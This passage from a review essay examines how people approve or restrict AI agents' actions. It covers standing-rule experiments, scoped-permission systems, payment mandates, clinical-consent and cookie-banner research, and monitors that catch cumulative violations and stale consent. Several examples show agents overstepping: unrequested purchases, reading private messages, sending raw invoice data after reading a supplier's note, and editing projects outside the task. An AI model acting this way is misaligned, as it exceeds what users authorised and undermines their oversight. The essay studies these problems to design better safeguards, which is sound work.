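Cao and colleagues also report that people refused only 7.1% of requests that came with an explanation, against 15.4% of those without one. The 7.1% leaves out 540 refusals, which the researchers mention but do not correct for. Some apps show their explanation on a separate screen, and if the user taps "not now" there, Android's prompt never appears. Adding these refusals to the 1,804 explained requests would raise the refusal rate to about 28%, so explanations may have helped people refuse requests as much as accept them.

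### Standing rules for an agent

An app usually does a limited set of things, while an agent can shop, write messages and read bank statements in one afternoon. In August 2026, Yan's experiment tested how standing rules work for such an agent. The 113 participants lived in the United States and did not work in the software industry. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, from sorting the inbox to finalizing travel plans.

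The day's tasks required 11 of the actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach: calling the airport to confirm the flight, buying travel insurance and a lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet, reading bank transactions and private messages, and announcing publicly that the user was travelling.

One group allowed or refused each action individually. For a second group, a model had sorted the actions beforehand. It let eight run, blocked none, and passed ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions. People in the third group set one rule for each of four categories before the day began. Five routine actions, such as looking up travel times, fitted no category and ran automatically for this group.

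| | Action approval | Automated triage | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach prompts approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated triage, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups let the agent do nearly everything the tasks required, so standing rules didn't make up for their weaker protection by allowing more useful work.

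The rules themselves allowed few of the overreach actions that went ahead. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. "Allow" rules let through 15 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, and participants approved the other 133 when the software asked them. Most participants had postponed their decisions by choosing "ask", and they then said yes more often than people who had set no rules.

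"Ask" was often a reasonable choice. When people had judged two examples from a category differently, they chose "ask" for that category in 53 of 66 cases. Participants also couldn't know what the agent would try. A "never" rule for private data would have blocked two overreach actions and nothing useful, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. People set six "never" rules in total across the other three categories. Yan's figures imply that these six rules blocked 11 overreach actions and 11 actions that the tasks required.

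### Why people approved more after setting rules

Yan warns that the approval rates aren't directly comparable. People with rules saw a prompt only if they had chosen "ask", so the 66.8% excludes the strictest people, who had chosen "never". This can explain only a small part of the gap. Of all overreach actions, including those that "never" rules blocked, 60% went ahead with standing rules and 40% with action approval.

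Fewer prompts can't be the explanation either, because automated triage produced about as few prompts and people using it approved 46% of the overreach. Haste also doesn't explain it, because people with standing rules spent about nine seconds on each prompt, slightly more than the eight seconds spent by people asked to approve every action. However, the prompts were harder on average under standing rules.

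People may have interpreted the prompts differently. Yan told the triage group that the assistant would ask about actions it was unsure of, so people in that group had reason to suspect a problem whenever a prompt appeared, which they wouldn't have if their own "ask" rule had triggered it. People may also have felt that they had already dealt with the risks by setting rules. The experiment didn't test either explanation. All three groups reported a high sense of control, so feeling in control did not indicate better protection.

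Some participants may have liked the extras. All 31 people with an "ask" rule for messages approved the call to the airport, which doesn't seem like a serious mistake. But participants were also more permissive about their privacy, with 17 of 23 letting the agent read their private messages, compared with 12 of 34 in the action-approval group. In 56 cases, participants had said before the task that the agent should never do something, set an "ask" rule for it anyway, and then got a prompt about it. They approved 24 of these prompts.

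Uneven recruitment weakens the comparison. Yan assigned people to the three groups at random, but the standing-rules group ended up much smaller than the others, so he recruited more people for it alone. They made up more than half of its final 35 members. In the original random sample, standing rules did slightly worse than in the full sample, blocking 25 points less overreach than action approval and 19 points less than triage. The late recruits therefore do not explain the result, though the original sample had only 16 people with standing rules.

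The session was also too short for participants to benefit from reusing their rules, which is the main advantage of standing rules. They spent roughly 31 seconds setting rules and 98 seconds answering prompts. On a second, similar day, they would not have needed to set rules and would have saved about 44 seconds compared with approving every action. They might also have replaced some "ask" rules once they had seen what the agent did. On the other hand, weeks of prompts could have made them less attentive, and nobody in the experiment had real money or messages at stake.

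Yan suggests showing users examples of what each rule would cover before they choose it. He also proposes that software detect repeated approvals and offer a narrower rule, such as allowing messages to one person while still requiring approval for new recipients.

### Turning an answer into a limited rule

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, May 2026) presents ConLeash, a research system that does something close to this. It is designed for agents that use the Model Context Protocol, where "always allow" usually applies to a whole tool. So a user who permanently allows a search tool so that it can search one folder of sales documents has also allowed it to search their entire home directory.

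ConLeash describes each action by four features:

- **Source** is where the data comes from, such as one file, its folder or anywhere on the computer.
- **Destination** is where the data goes, such as the agent's working memory or the public internet.
- **Sensitivity** is whether the data is private or came from something private.
- **Effect** is what the action does, such as reading, writing, deleting or running a program.

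An earlier approval covers a new action only if the action stays within it in all four respects. When no approval covers the action, or the closest rules disagree, ConLeash asks the user and offers a few answers, some broader than others. On the conference trip, a user who lets the agent save the airline's receipt in a folder could approve only that file or the whole folder. If they approve the whole folder, the agent can save the hotel's receipt there without a prompt. ConLeash would still ask before the agent deleted a receipt, because that has a different effect, or emailed one to a stranger.

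Users can also write absolute rules in ordinary language, such as "never send files outside /project/ to external recipients". A language model translates these rules into code, and the rules override any permission. The software tracks private data as the agent works with it, so the agent can't get around such a rule by compressing a private file and emailing the archive.

The researchers tested ConLeash on 984 sequences of actions involving 13 real tool servers. A language model wrote the sequences, and the researchers reviewed them. ConLeash made the right decision at 98.2% of the 3,538 steps. It allowed 98.3% of the actions that stayed within earlier approvals and caught 99.4% of those that should have led to a prompt or a block. It did less well on sequences that combined several servers, getting every step right in 83% of them.

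They then replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers. Of 1,435 actions, 291 went beyond what the developer had previously authorised. ConLeash caught 278 of these, Claude Code's automated reviewer caught six, and "always allow" caught none. Li and colleagues attribute the reviewer's low count to its scope rather than a faulty design, since it judges whether an action is risky in itself and doesn't track what the user has authorised before. They also used ConLeash's own definition of a boundary to decide which actions went beyond it. On these figures, ConLeash would probably still interrupt about one action in five, or six times in an average session.

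Speed may also be a problem. Checking an action against the rules took about eight milliseconds, but a language model first took 4.7 seconds to work out the four features. Although the rule-checking is exact, the model's mistakes can still lead to wrong decisions.

In a study, 16 people chose "always allow" in 46% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13% with ordinary prompts. That is a good sign if the permissions they granted were narrow, and it fits the finding that Android users often chose a narrower option when they had one. Fifteen of the 16 preferred ConLeash. Its language model correctly translated 45 of the 48 absolute rules that participants wrote, but failed on vague ones such as "don't touch my photos".

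The participants came from university mailing lists and LinkedIn, and all had used AI agents before. More importantly, the published results show how often people chose limited permissions, but not how often they refused when an agent later tried to exceed those limits. In Yan's experiment, most of the protection was lost at that point. ConLeash can flag the right action, but if users approve two-thirds of what they see, much of its accuracy is wasted.

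### How rules widen

A rule that approves a category of action also has to be narrow, but many rules in Claude Code appear to be broad. According to Anthropic's figures from June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allowed some shell commands without asking. Five per cent allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that runs code in a language such as Python. The second kind of rule looks narrower, but a Python program can delete files or upload data, so Anthropic considers it essentially equivalent to allowing every command.

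It isn't clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those who had written rules. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule had in effect allowed everything; if they are shares of those who had written rules, about half had. Either way, the share of users with such rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Writing rules by hand is also only one way to avoid approval prompts, since many users click "don't ask again" or bypass the checks altogether.

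Some of this may be sensible, for example when an agent works on a test machine with nothing valuable on it. But the way products ask for permission also makes rules broader. A prompt offers "always allow" when the user wants to get rid of it, whereas tightening a rule means opening the settings later, when nothing is interrupting the work. Thirteen of the 16 people in the ConLeash study said they used "always allow" simply to dismiss prompts. On Android, people made 8% of their permission decisions in the settings menu, and 40% of those removed a permission, so only about 3% of all decisions narrowed a permission afterwards.

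While Claude Code's automated reviewer is on, it ignores the broadest rules, such as an "allow" rule for all Python commands. These rules apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. Ignoring them closes a large gap in oversight, but it also means that users need to know which mode the agent is in, as well as their own rules, to tell what it will do.

### Permission to pay within limits

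Spending is easier to limit than most things, because software can add up amounts and check dates. ConLeash's four features include neither amounts nor dates, so it couldn't express the $900 limit for the conference trip or a permission that ends on Friday. Payment companies are building such limits into mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorised.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard that Google announced in September 2025, uses one mandate for what the agent may buy and another for how it may pay. Google has since given the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for standards that replace passwords. The latest release announced on the protocol's site is version 0.2, from 28 April 2026, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*.

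The protocol has separate modes for approving a single purchase and for granting authority within limits. In the first, the user is present, sees the finished order, and approves it and its payment. In the second, the user is absent during the purchase and has signed "open" mandates beforehand that contain only limits. When the agent finds something that fits, it fills in the details and signs "closed" mandates for that purchase. Google gives the example of an agent buying limited-run tickets the moment they go on sale. Action approval would work badly there, because the tickets could sell out before the user saw the prompt.

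AP2's *Payment Mandate* lets the user restrict the size of a payment, the total budget, who may receive the money, which card the agent may use, and whether it may reuse the mandate. The *Checkout Mandate* can restrict the shops and the items, and it can expire. For the conference trip, the user might sign mandates for up to $900 in total, on one card, with a few named airlines and hotel companies, until Friday. The agent could then pay for the $430 flight and the $390 hotel. If the hotel's price rose to $490, the payment would fail because the total would be $920. After Friday, the agent couldn't use the mandates for another trip.

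The mandates would stop the $25 lounge pass only if the user had also restricted which items the agent could buy, because the pass fits the budget and the airline that sells it is on the list. A user who forgets about extras would therefore get the same result as with an ordinary "allow" rule, except that the agent could spend at most $80 on them after paying for the flight and hotel.

Merchants and payment companies receive the closed mandates, so the limits don't depend on the agent remembering an instruction. AP2's *Flow Examples* also forbids the agent from creating a second, overlapping mandate for a purchase until it has a receipt showing that the first attempt failed. This would keep it from paying twice when the airline's payment page stops responding.

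The protocol doesn't specify how an agent chooses between several open mandates. Suppose the user has also signed one for $200 of household shopping, with no limits on shops or items. If the travel mandate rules out the lounge pass, the agent could pay for it with the household one. The agent would have followed both mandates, but the user would have paid for something they thought they had excluded.

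Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, expects signed records to help settle disputes, because they show what the user authorised and whether the purchase stayed within those terms. The Alliance is also working on Verifiable Intent, a format from Mastercard that lets banks and merchants check this evidence independently. Such a record would help a customer whose agent spent $920 against a limit of $900. It would be much less useful to someone who hurriedly signed a limit of $5,000, because it would show that they had agreed to that amount.

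## What approvers are shown, and what they understand

A signed record can prove that someone agreed to a $5,000 limit, but not that they understood what an agent could do with it. Medical researchers have studied this gap for decades by asking clinical trial participants what they agreed to.

### What trial participants understand

*Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) combined 103 studies covering 135 groups, mostly adult patients and the parents of child participants. About three-quarters of participants knew they were taking part in research and that they could leave at any time. Only 52% understood randomisation, in which chance decides who gets which treatment.

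Two-thirds of participants understood the possible risks, but only 55% could name one. Not all the studies measured both, so the exact size of that gap is unreliable. But participants also did worse on several topics when researchers asked open questions than when they listed possible answers. Tam and colleagues suspect that listed answers make people look better informed than they are. Tests of permission prompts would have the same problem, because a user who can pick "this shares my passport number" from four options may not have thought of it before tapping "allow".

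Understanding didn't improve over the 30 years the studies covered, despite many attempts to make consent better. Trials may have become harder to explain in that time, which would hide some progress.

Understanding also varied widely around these averages. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) reviewed 14 studies and found that the share of participants who understood randomisation ranged from 10% to 96%. The 10% comes from a study of 105 rheumatology patients in Argentina. More than 80% of them recalled reading the whole consent form, and 51% rated their own knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14% had a high level of knowledge when tested.

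### What makes a form easier to understand

Researchers have tried shorter forms, plainer language, longer conversations, quizzes and videos. In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026) asked 334 American adults to imagine they were patients considering a stroke-prevention trial. Each person read one of three forms, chosen at random, then answered 14 questions without looking back at it.

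| Form | Estimated reading time | Correct answers | Identified the drug's most common risk | Felt well informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 21 pages | 31 minutes | 65.7% | 31.1% | 93.2% |
| Plain language, 14 pages | 18 minutes | 79.3% | 68.2% | 96.2% |
| Plain language, 3 pages | 6 minutes | 69.3% | 57.3% | 95.9% |

A drug company had used the 21-page form in a real trial. For the 14-page version, Emanuel and colleagues removed repetition, shortened the sentences, put the risks in tables and added timelines of clinic visits. The three-page form used the same plain style, but its readers did not score reliably better than readers of the 21-page form. They were also the most likely to want more information about the trial's procedures. Plain writing therefore seems to help only if the form still contains enough detail.

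About 95% of readers felt well informed whichever form they had read. If a company asked its users whether they understood a permission prompt, it would probably get similarly positive answers.

These readers knew the researchers would test them, and a timer on each page encouraged them to read the whole page. People in a hurry would presumably do worse.

An earlier review, *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013), covered 54 interventions tested in randomised trials. Improved forms raised understanding by an average of 1.73 standard deviations, a very large effect, and longer discussions raised it by 0.53. The figure for forms looks too high, because only 41% of the improved forms produced a statistically significant gain and several raised average scores by just two or three percentage points.

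One of the more successful discussions was a phone call from a nurse to cancer patients, which was associated with an increase in scores from 66% to 83%. An agent could also answer questions about an approval prompt, such as what a file contains or whether a hotel refunds deposits. But the user would then be relying on the agent's account of an action it proposes.

In another trial, elderly volunteers retook a quiz up to three times if they got anything wrong, and scored 89% compared with 69% for the control group. Practising the same questions may explain part of the difference. Few people would put up with a quiz before each of 30 actions, but one or two questions might be reasonable before they approve a standing rule that lets an agent spend money for months.

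Video has been less successful. *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension* (Gouda, Glover and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 1,535 people deciding whether to join a real heart-health study. Everyone got an 11-page text, and three of the four groups also got a video of about 13 minutes, presented by a doctor, a patient or an animation. Among the 884 people who joined and answered the questions, 86% got at least five out of seven right, and none of the videos improved on the text alone. The scores were already high, so there was little room for improvement.

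Electronic forms may help somewhat more when they include features such as quizzes and explanations of terms. *Comparative Effectiveness of eConsent* (Cohen, Byrom and colleagues, 2023) found ten studies that compared electronic consent with paper and used well-established tests of understanding. Six found better understanding of at least some topics with electronic consent, and none found worse. People also took longer to finish the electronic forms, perhaps because they read more. Most of the review's authors worked in industry, including at a drug company.

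### Policies that almost nobody reads

Unlike people joining a trial, people asked to accept a privacy policy don't usually talk to staff or have their health at stake. McDonald and Cranor's *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* treats the time needed to read a policy as a form of payment. According to ABA Journal's *Want to Actually Read Online Privacy Policies?*, their 2008 study found that policies on the 75 most popular websites averaged about 2,500 words, which would take ten minutes to read. They estimated that an American visited 1,462 websites a year, so reading every policy would take 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day. Tkacik's *Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies* (2017) quotes Cranor, whose job is to study privacy policies, as saying that even she doesn't spend that long on them.

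In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) asked 543 people to join an invented social network called NameDrop. Its privacy policy should have taken about half an hour to read and its terms of service about 16 minutes. Three-quarters of the participants skipped the privacy policy by choosing a "quick join" button, and the others spent an average of 73 seconds on it. Everyone saw the terms of service and spent an average of 51 seconds on them.

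Of the participants, 97% agreed to the privacy policy and 93% to the terms. The terms let the network share data with employers and the US National Security Agency, and demanded the user's first-born child as payment, but 98% of participants missed these clauses. The few who declined the terms had spent 90 seconds longer on them than those who agreed, perhaps because reading led them to refuse, or because wary people read more. The researchers later repeated the exercise with similar results. YFile, York University's news site, reports that 78% agreed to the privacy policy without opening it, and that the others spent about 70 seconds on it.

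A permission prompt is far shorter, and most people could read one in a few seconds. Even a careful reader may miss a reason to refuse, though, because the prompt describes only the next step and the reason may lie in an earlier one.

### A harmless request that completes something forbidden

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". After reading a note from a supplier, the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

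An approver could read and understand every word of the prompt and still make the wrong decision. The request looks fine because the agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. But sending the file would give the auditor the data that the user wanted to withhold.

Asking the user to approve a plan or a category of action wouldn't necessarily catch the mistake. A plan might include the step "send the totals to the auditor", which the user would rightly approve before the agent put the wrong data in the file. A standing rule that allowed emails to the auditor would let the agent send the file without asking the user.

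Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, because a person can recognise it only by connecting the request with earlier events. A payment to a company the user has banned is a local violation, visible in the request itself. Clearer wording about the recipient and the amount helps approvers spot the payment to the banned company, but not the problem with the invoices.

If the user were shown a complete log of the agent's actions, they would still have to find the important entries and work out that they matter. In the invoice task, those are the entries that record the agent selecting the raw rows and writing the file.

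The display that Hossain and colleagues designed does this work for the user:

- It quotes the user's original restriction word for word.
- It names the exact tool, file and recipient, taken from a separate record of events and not from the agent's description.
- It states the combined effect in plain language, in this case that the attachment contains data from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor.
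- It links that statement to the log entries that support it.

The display doesn't label the action a violation. The user has to compare the effect with the restriction and decide.

### Four displays of the same requests

To test the design, Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and divided them into four groups of 20, each using a different display. Every participant made 12 decisions, 960 in all, about tasks involving email, calendars, shared documents or purchasing. Six of each person's requests were legitimate and six would have broken the user's instructions.

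| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension questions correct | Median decision time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt with a short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds | 27.3 |
| Prompt with the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds | 31.6 |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds | 44.3 |
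| The same facts, with a summary of consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Adding the exact details cut unsafe approvals by almost 12 percentage points, and people took seven seconds longer. Adding the user's instructions and the log cut unsafe approvals by a further 11 points, but people took another 15 seconds and had to put in much more effort.

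Every fact in the summary of consequences was also in the log, so any difference in results between the two displays should come from how they arranged the facts. People with the summary approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests, compared with 39 for people with the log. After statistical adjustment, the best estimate is that the summary reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The summary may therefore have made no difference to safety. The evidence that it saved time is a little stronger, though it saved only about five seconds per decision.

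Approval of legitimate requests fell slightly with each richer display, from 110 of 120 to 103, so some of the extra safety may have come from people refusing more of everything. This can't explain most of it, because people also got better at telling the requests apart. The gap between the two approval rates grew from 37 points with the plain prompt to 62 with the summary.

The plain prompt may have done worse in this experiment than it would in real use. It didn't repeat the user's instructions, and the participants were judging other people's tasks. Someone supervising their own agent would often remember asking for totals only. On the other hand, half the requests were unsafe, so participants had good reason to stay suspicious. In ordinary use, unsafe requests are rare and attention fades with repetition.

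The summary also failed on tasks where a violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either display. Thirty decisions are too few to settle the question, but Hossain and colleagues think one statement may be too compressed to explain a file that came from a second file, which came from a third. They suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step explanation for such cases.

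How much the extra time matters depends on what people are asked to approve. On the conference trip, replacing plain prompts with summaries would add about a minute and a half across the five prompts about outside effects. Over 100 prompts, it would increase the total from 27 minutes to 55. A product could hardly show summaries for every action, but it could show them for the few that send data away or spend money.

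#### If the summary is wrong

The participants saw only correct summaries. A real product would have to produce them automatically, with software that records which files the agent read and which new files it made from them. Hossain and colleagues tested such a monitor on 120 prepared cases in which the next action would have broken the user's instructions. It detected 107, missed seven, and marked the other six as having too little evidence to judge. It also raised false alarms on five of 120 legitimate cases.

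The monitor caught 38 of 40 local violations but only 69 of 80 cumulative ones. It caught 48 of the cumulative violations without its record of which file came from which, and 51 when it had that record but the log was missing some of the agent's activity. The need for a complete log is a serious limitation for everyday agents, which use websites and apps from many companies that don't share one.

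A wrong summary could be worse than none, because a user who reads that the attachment "contains invoice totals" has less reason to open the file than one who sees only its name. The links to log entries are meant to make checking easy, but the experiment didn't test whether people follow them when a summary is wrong. Hossain and colleagues recommend a study with deliberately false or incomplete summaries.

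### When the effect changes after the yes

Even an accurate approval prompt can go out of date while the user is deciding. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, calls this stale consent. The agent sends exactly the request the user approved, but by then the request has a different effect.

The paper lists five causes. The examples here are invented.

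| Cause | What the user approves | What changes before the action runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A name stands for a group | Emailing the itinerary to the "organisers" list | The conference adds a sponsor to the list | The sponsor gets the itinerary too |
| The software repeats a search | Deleting every receipt in the "old" folder | The user's partner moves this year's receipts there | The agent deletes those as well |
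| The software fills in a blank | Creating a calendar event with the usual settings | The default changes from private to public | Everyone can see the event |
| A label moves to another item | Sharing the latest version of a talk | A co-author saves an unfinished draft | The organisers get the draft |
| The underlying facts change | Refunding a customer's order in full | The customer adds an item to the order | The refund is larger than expected |

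The user understood the prompt in each of these cases, and careful reading would not have helped. The longer a prompt waits for an answer, the more likely something is to change, so approving it after lunch is riskier than approving it immediately. Plans carry more of this risk than single actions because their last steps may run hours after the user approved them.

To solve this, the paper proposes EffectGuard, a program that sits between the agent and its tools. It first does a trial run of the risky action to find out its effect, such as which 12 files the agent would delete. The user then approves that effect instead of the request. Just before the real action, EffectGuard works out the effect again and allows the action only if the effect is still within what the user approved. If the agent would now delete 13 files, the approval no longer covers the action.

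The researchers tested this on 1,377 valid requests that language models produced in four controlled settings. In 7.8% of cases, ordinary approval led to unsafe effects broader than the user had approved, whether it covered a tool, a session or the exact wording of a request. With EffectGuard, there were no such effects.

That result is less surprising than it looks, because EffectGuard checks for the same kind of broadening that the study counted. The 7.8% also comes from controlled tests, so it doesn't measure how often stale consent occurs in everyday use. The everyday rate would depend heavily on how companies build their tools. Tools that accepted changeable references, such as a list name or "latest version", created far more opportunities for stale consent than tools that required specific items.

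Two simpler methods also did worse than EffectGuard. One cancels the approval if anything relevant has changed since the user gave it. This prevented every unsafe effect but also blocked harmless actions, as it might if one of the 12 files was already gone. The other replaces references with specific values before asking for approval, so the user sees 14 email addresses instead of "organisers". This was possible in only 49% of cases, and it still allowed some unsafe effects where a label could be reassigned or the software filled in a missing value.

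A smaller effect isn't always safer. If a user approves copying 12 photos to a backup and then deleting the originals, an agent that copies only 11 has reason to stop before deleting any. A check like EffectGuard's would need to treat the copying and the deletion as one effect to detect the problem.

*LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a safeguard that, like EffectMatch, ties a user's confirmation to the exact proposal and the current state of the data, and lets the agent use that confirmation only once.

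All of these methods need reliable information about what an action will do. A database often allows a dry run of a deletion, but an airline may not offer one for a payment. For payments, a limit like those in AP2's mandates is more practical.

Showing the effect of an action should also make prompts easier to understand. A user who sees "Delete 212 files, including 40 from this month" can question the deletion immediately, whereas one who sees only a command that deletes everything matching a pattern must first work out how many files that includes.

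### What developers say they understand

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners in the summer of 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission.

In the survey, 73% of respondents said they fully understood their agent's behaviour. Almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain themselves in conversation, described only partial understanding or none. This resembles the difference between listed answers and open questions in the medical studies, although the survey and interview samples are not directly comparable. One interviewee reported understanding "only observable things", such as the agent's output, and not what happened behind them.

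In the same survey, 63% doubted whether agents were doing what they claimed, so at least a third of respondents must have both claimed full understanding and expressed this doubt. They may have meant that they understood how agents work in general, which is little help in deciding whether to approve a particular request.

About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% skimmed them, and 21% approved by default. Some looked mainly at the file name (32%) or at the command or title (25%), which are the parts of the request that look harmless in the invoice example.

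Respondents also had sensible rules for when to be careful. About 77% looked more closely at requests to change or delete something or to gain greater powers over the computer, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. Two-thirds were less likely to approve something that didn't fit the task. These habits would help with a sudden request to delete a folder, but much less with report.csv, because the user expects the agent to send the auditor a file.

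About 62% of respondents said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, 59% ruled out email and other personal information, and 56% ruled out administrator powers. Yan's experiment showed that people don't always keep to such limits when a prompt appears. Salerno and colleagues relied on self-reports, so their figures are better evidence of what developers want to protect than of what they refuse in practice. Their volunteers also work with software for a living, and most other users probably understand less about what an agent is doing.

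#### What they would like to see

The interviewees cared whether they could undo an action. One was wary of deletions but relied on backups and on Git, which keeps earlier versions of code. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether the user can reverse an action, and how. For the old hotel room, that might be "You can't get this room back at the same price, and you will lose a $60 deposit." Hossain and colleagues didn't test displays with this information, though it would often matter more than the name of the tool.

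Developers want more information but don't always read what they already get. In the survey, 58% wanted a permanent record of what the agent had done, and 46% wanted to see more clearly what it had accessed. But 42% sometimes skipped the agent's reasoning or read only part of it because of time, fatigue or the amount of text. Hossain and colleagues' participants also found the full log far more demanding than a plain prompt. A record is still worth keeping for review afterwards, but a prompt should show only the few facts that affect the decision.

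Permissions can also fail to match what the user wanted. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, and the agent changed other projects too. Its permissions allowed those changes, but the task didn't include them. An approver could see that difference in a prompt that lists the projects the agent intends to change, but not in a prompt for "access to this workspace".

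Refusals can be just as unclear. When an agent took another route after several refusals, one interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected them. Salerno and colleagues want products to distinguish between "you may not read my passwords file" and "do not attempt anything that needs my password". With a single "deny" button, the agent has to guess which the user meant. Separate buttons for refusing the action and ruling out the whole approach would let the user specify.

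## How the design of a request steers the answer

A missing button can be an oversight, but it can also be deliberate, because a company gets more yeses when it removes a way to say no. A dark pattern, a term that dates from 2010, is an interface design that pushes people towards a choice they would not otherwise make. Some of the best evidence on how dark patterns affect consent comes from cookie banners, the notices in which websites ask visitors to accept tracking.

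Five mechanisms matter most for consent:

- **Defaults** settle what happens if the person changes nothing, for example when a banner's boxes are already ticked.
- **Unequal effort** makes one answer easier to give. "Accept all" may take one click and refusing three.
- **Bundling** ties several decisions to a single yes.
- **Repeated asking** brings the question back after a no but not after a yes.
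- **Loaded wording** makes a refusal sound foolish or obscures what a yes does.

These mechanisms aren't always manipulative. Any form with checkboxes needs a default, and a shortcut can save time for people who know what they want. Machuletz and Böhme (2019), in *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*, cite five warning signs: the design favours one choice, conceals its influence, creates false beliefs, hides or delays information, or limits the options. They count a highlighted "accept" button as favouring one choice.

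Designs that steer the user's answer are normal on cookie banners. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) describes a manual check of consent notices on 300 news websites, which found dark patterns in 297 of them.

### Three experiments with cookie banners

*(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) tested cookie banners on 82,890 visitors to a German shopping website, most of whom did not know they were in a study. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) gave 40 US residents a browser extension that added banners in eight designs to the websites they normally visited. Each person answered 32 banners. Machuletz and Böhme had 150 students, mostly in their first year of computer science, search for a flight on an invented website that first asked about cookies.

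| Change to the banner | Study | Effect on accepting everything |
|---|---|---|
| Category boxes ticked in advance instead of empty | Utz and colleagues | Up from 0.16% to 83.55% |
| Highlighted "select all" button added | Machuletz and Böhme | Up from 23% to 54% |
| "Reject all" removed from the first page | Nouwens and colleagues | Up 22 to 23 percentage points |
| Purposes listed on the first page | Nouwens and colleagues | Down 9 points |
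| Companies listed on the first page | Nouwens and colleagues | Down 20 points |
| Purposes and companies both listed | Nouwens and colleagues | Down 12 points |

The first row counts only visitors who accepted or refused everything. It excludes those who ignored the banner or chose only some categories. Of the 1,239 counted visitors who saw empty boxes, two accepted everything. A company that supplies banners gave Utz and colleagues records from about 2,000 other websites, where the figures were 5.6% with empty boxes and 98.8% with ticked ones.

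Neither figure measures what visitors wanted, because most visitors submitted the boxes without changing them. When the German website offered two plain buttons, "accept" and "decline", more visitors accepted than declined. Accepting everything took one click with the buttons and several with the empty boxes, so effort may explain much of the difference.

The students' banner had three empty boxes and a grey button to confirm the selection. Some students also saw a yellow button that accepted all three purposes, whatever they had ticked. In the two groups that saw the yellow button, 19 students ticked at least one box and then pressed it. Some of them had presumably chosen what they wanted and then overridden it by accident.

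Students who saw the yellow button also remembered their answers less well. About 74% could correctly say what they had agreed to, compared with 90% of those who saw the same three boxes without the button. Those who saw the button also regretted their choice more once the researchers told them what they had chosen.

Recall and regret would be good tests for permission prompts too. If many users can't say a minute later whether they approved one payment or all payments, the prompt probably misled them, even if the company didn't intend it to.

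### Detailed choices on the first page or behind it

Because the GDPR requires separate consent for separate purposes, many banners have a second page where visitors can choose purposes or companies one by one. Nouwens and colleagues found that in 93% of cases participants never left the first page, though seven of the eight designs had a link to more options. Moving "reject all" behind that link therefore had much the same effect as removing it.

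Putting the detailed choices on the first page lowered acceptance, but only 17 of 1,280 answers accepted a particular selection of purposes or companies. The lists seem to have worked mainly as a warning. The warning may have been too strong for companies, because the researchers had mixed well-known names with unfamiliar ones and strings of gibberish. This could explain why listing companies alone reduced acceptance by 20 points.

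The sample was also small, young and well educated, and the participants knew they were in a study about web tracking, so the size of these effects could easily differ elsewhere. The finding that people ignore information they have to click to see is more reliable, because it held even for these participants, who probably knew and cared more about privacy than most.

A short list of purposes doesn't seem to burden people much. Among students who saw the yellow button, those with three purposes took a median of 5.4 seconds to answer and those with one purpose took 3.2 seconds. The two groups rated the task about equally difficult. Machuletz and Böhme didn't test longer lists.

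People make finer choices when they have come specifically to choose. Users of the Danish meta-consent app, for example, gave quite different answers for public and commercial research. A website's consent banner, by contrast, interrupts visitors who want to read a page, and an agent's prompt usually interrupts a task the user wants finished.

For the conference trip, this suggests putting the two or three decisions that could go badly on the first screen. The plan could show "give the airline your passport details" and "cancel the old hotel room" as separate lines that the user answers separately. If the user leaves a line unanswered, the agent can ask again when it reaches that step, which is a neutral default that cookie banners usually lack.

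### Steering that agents already contain

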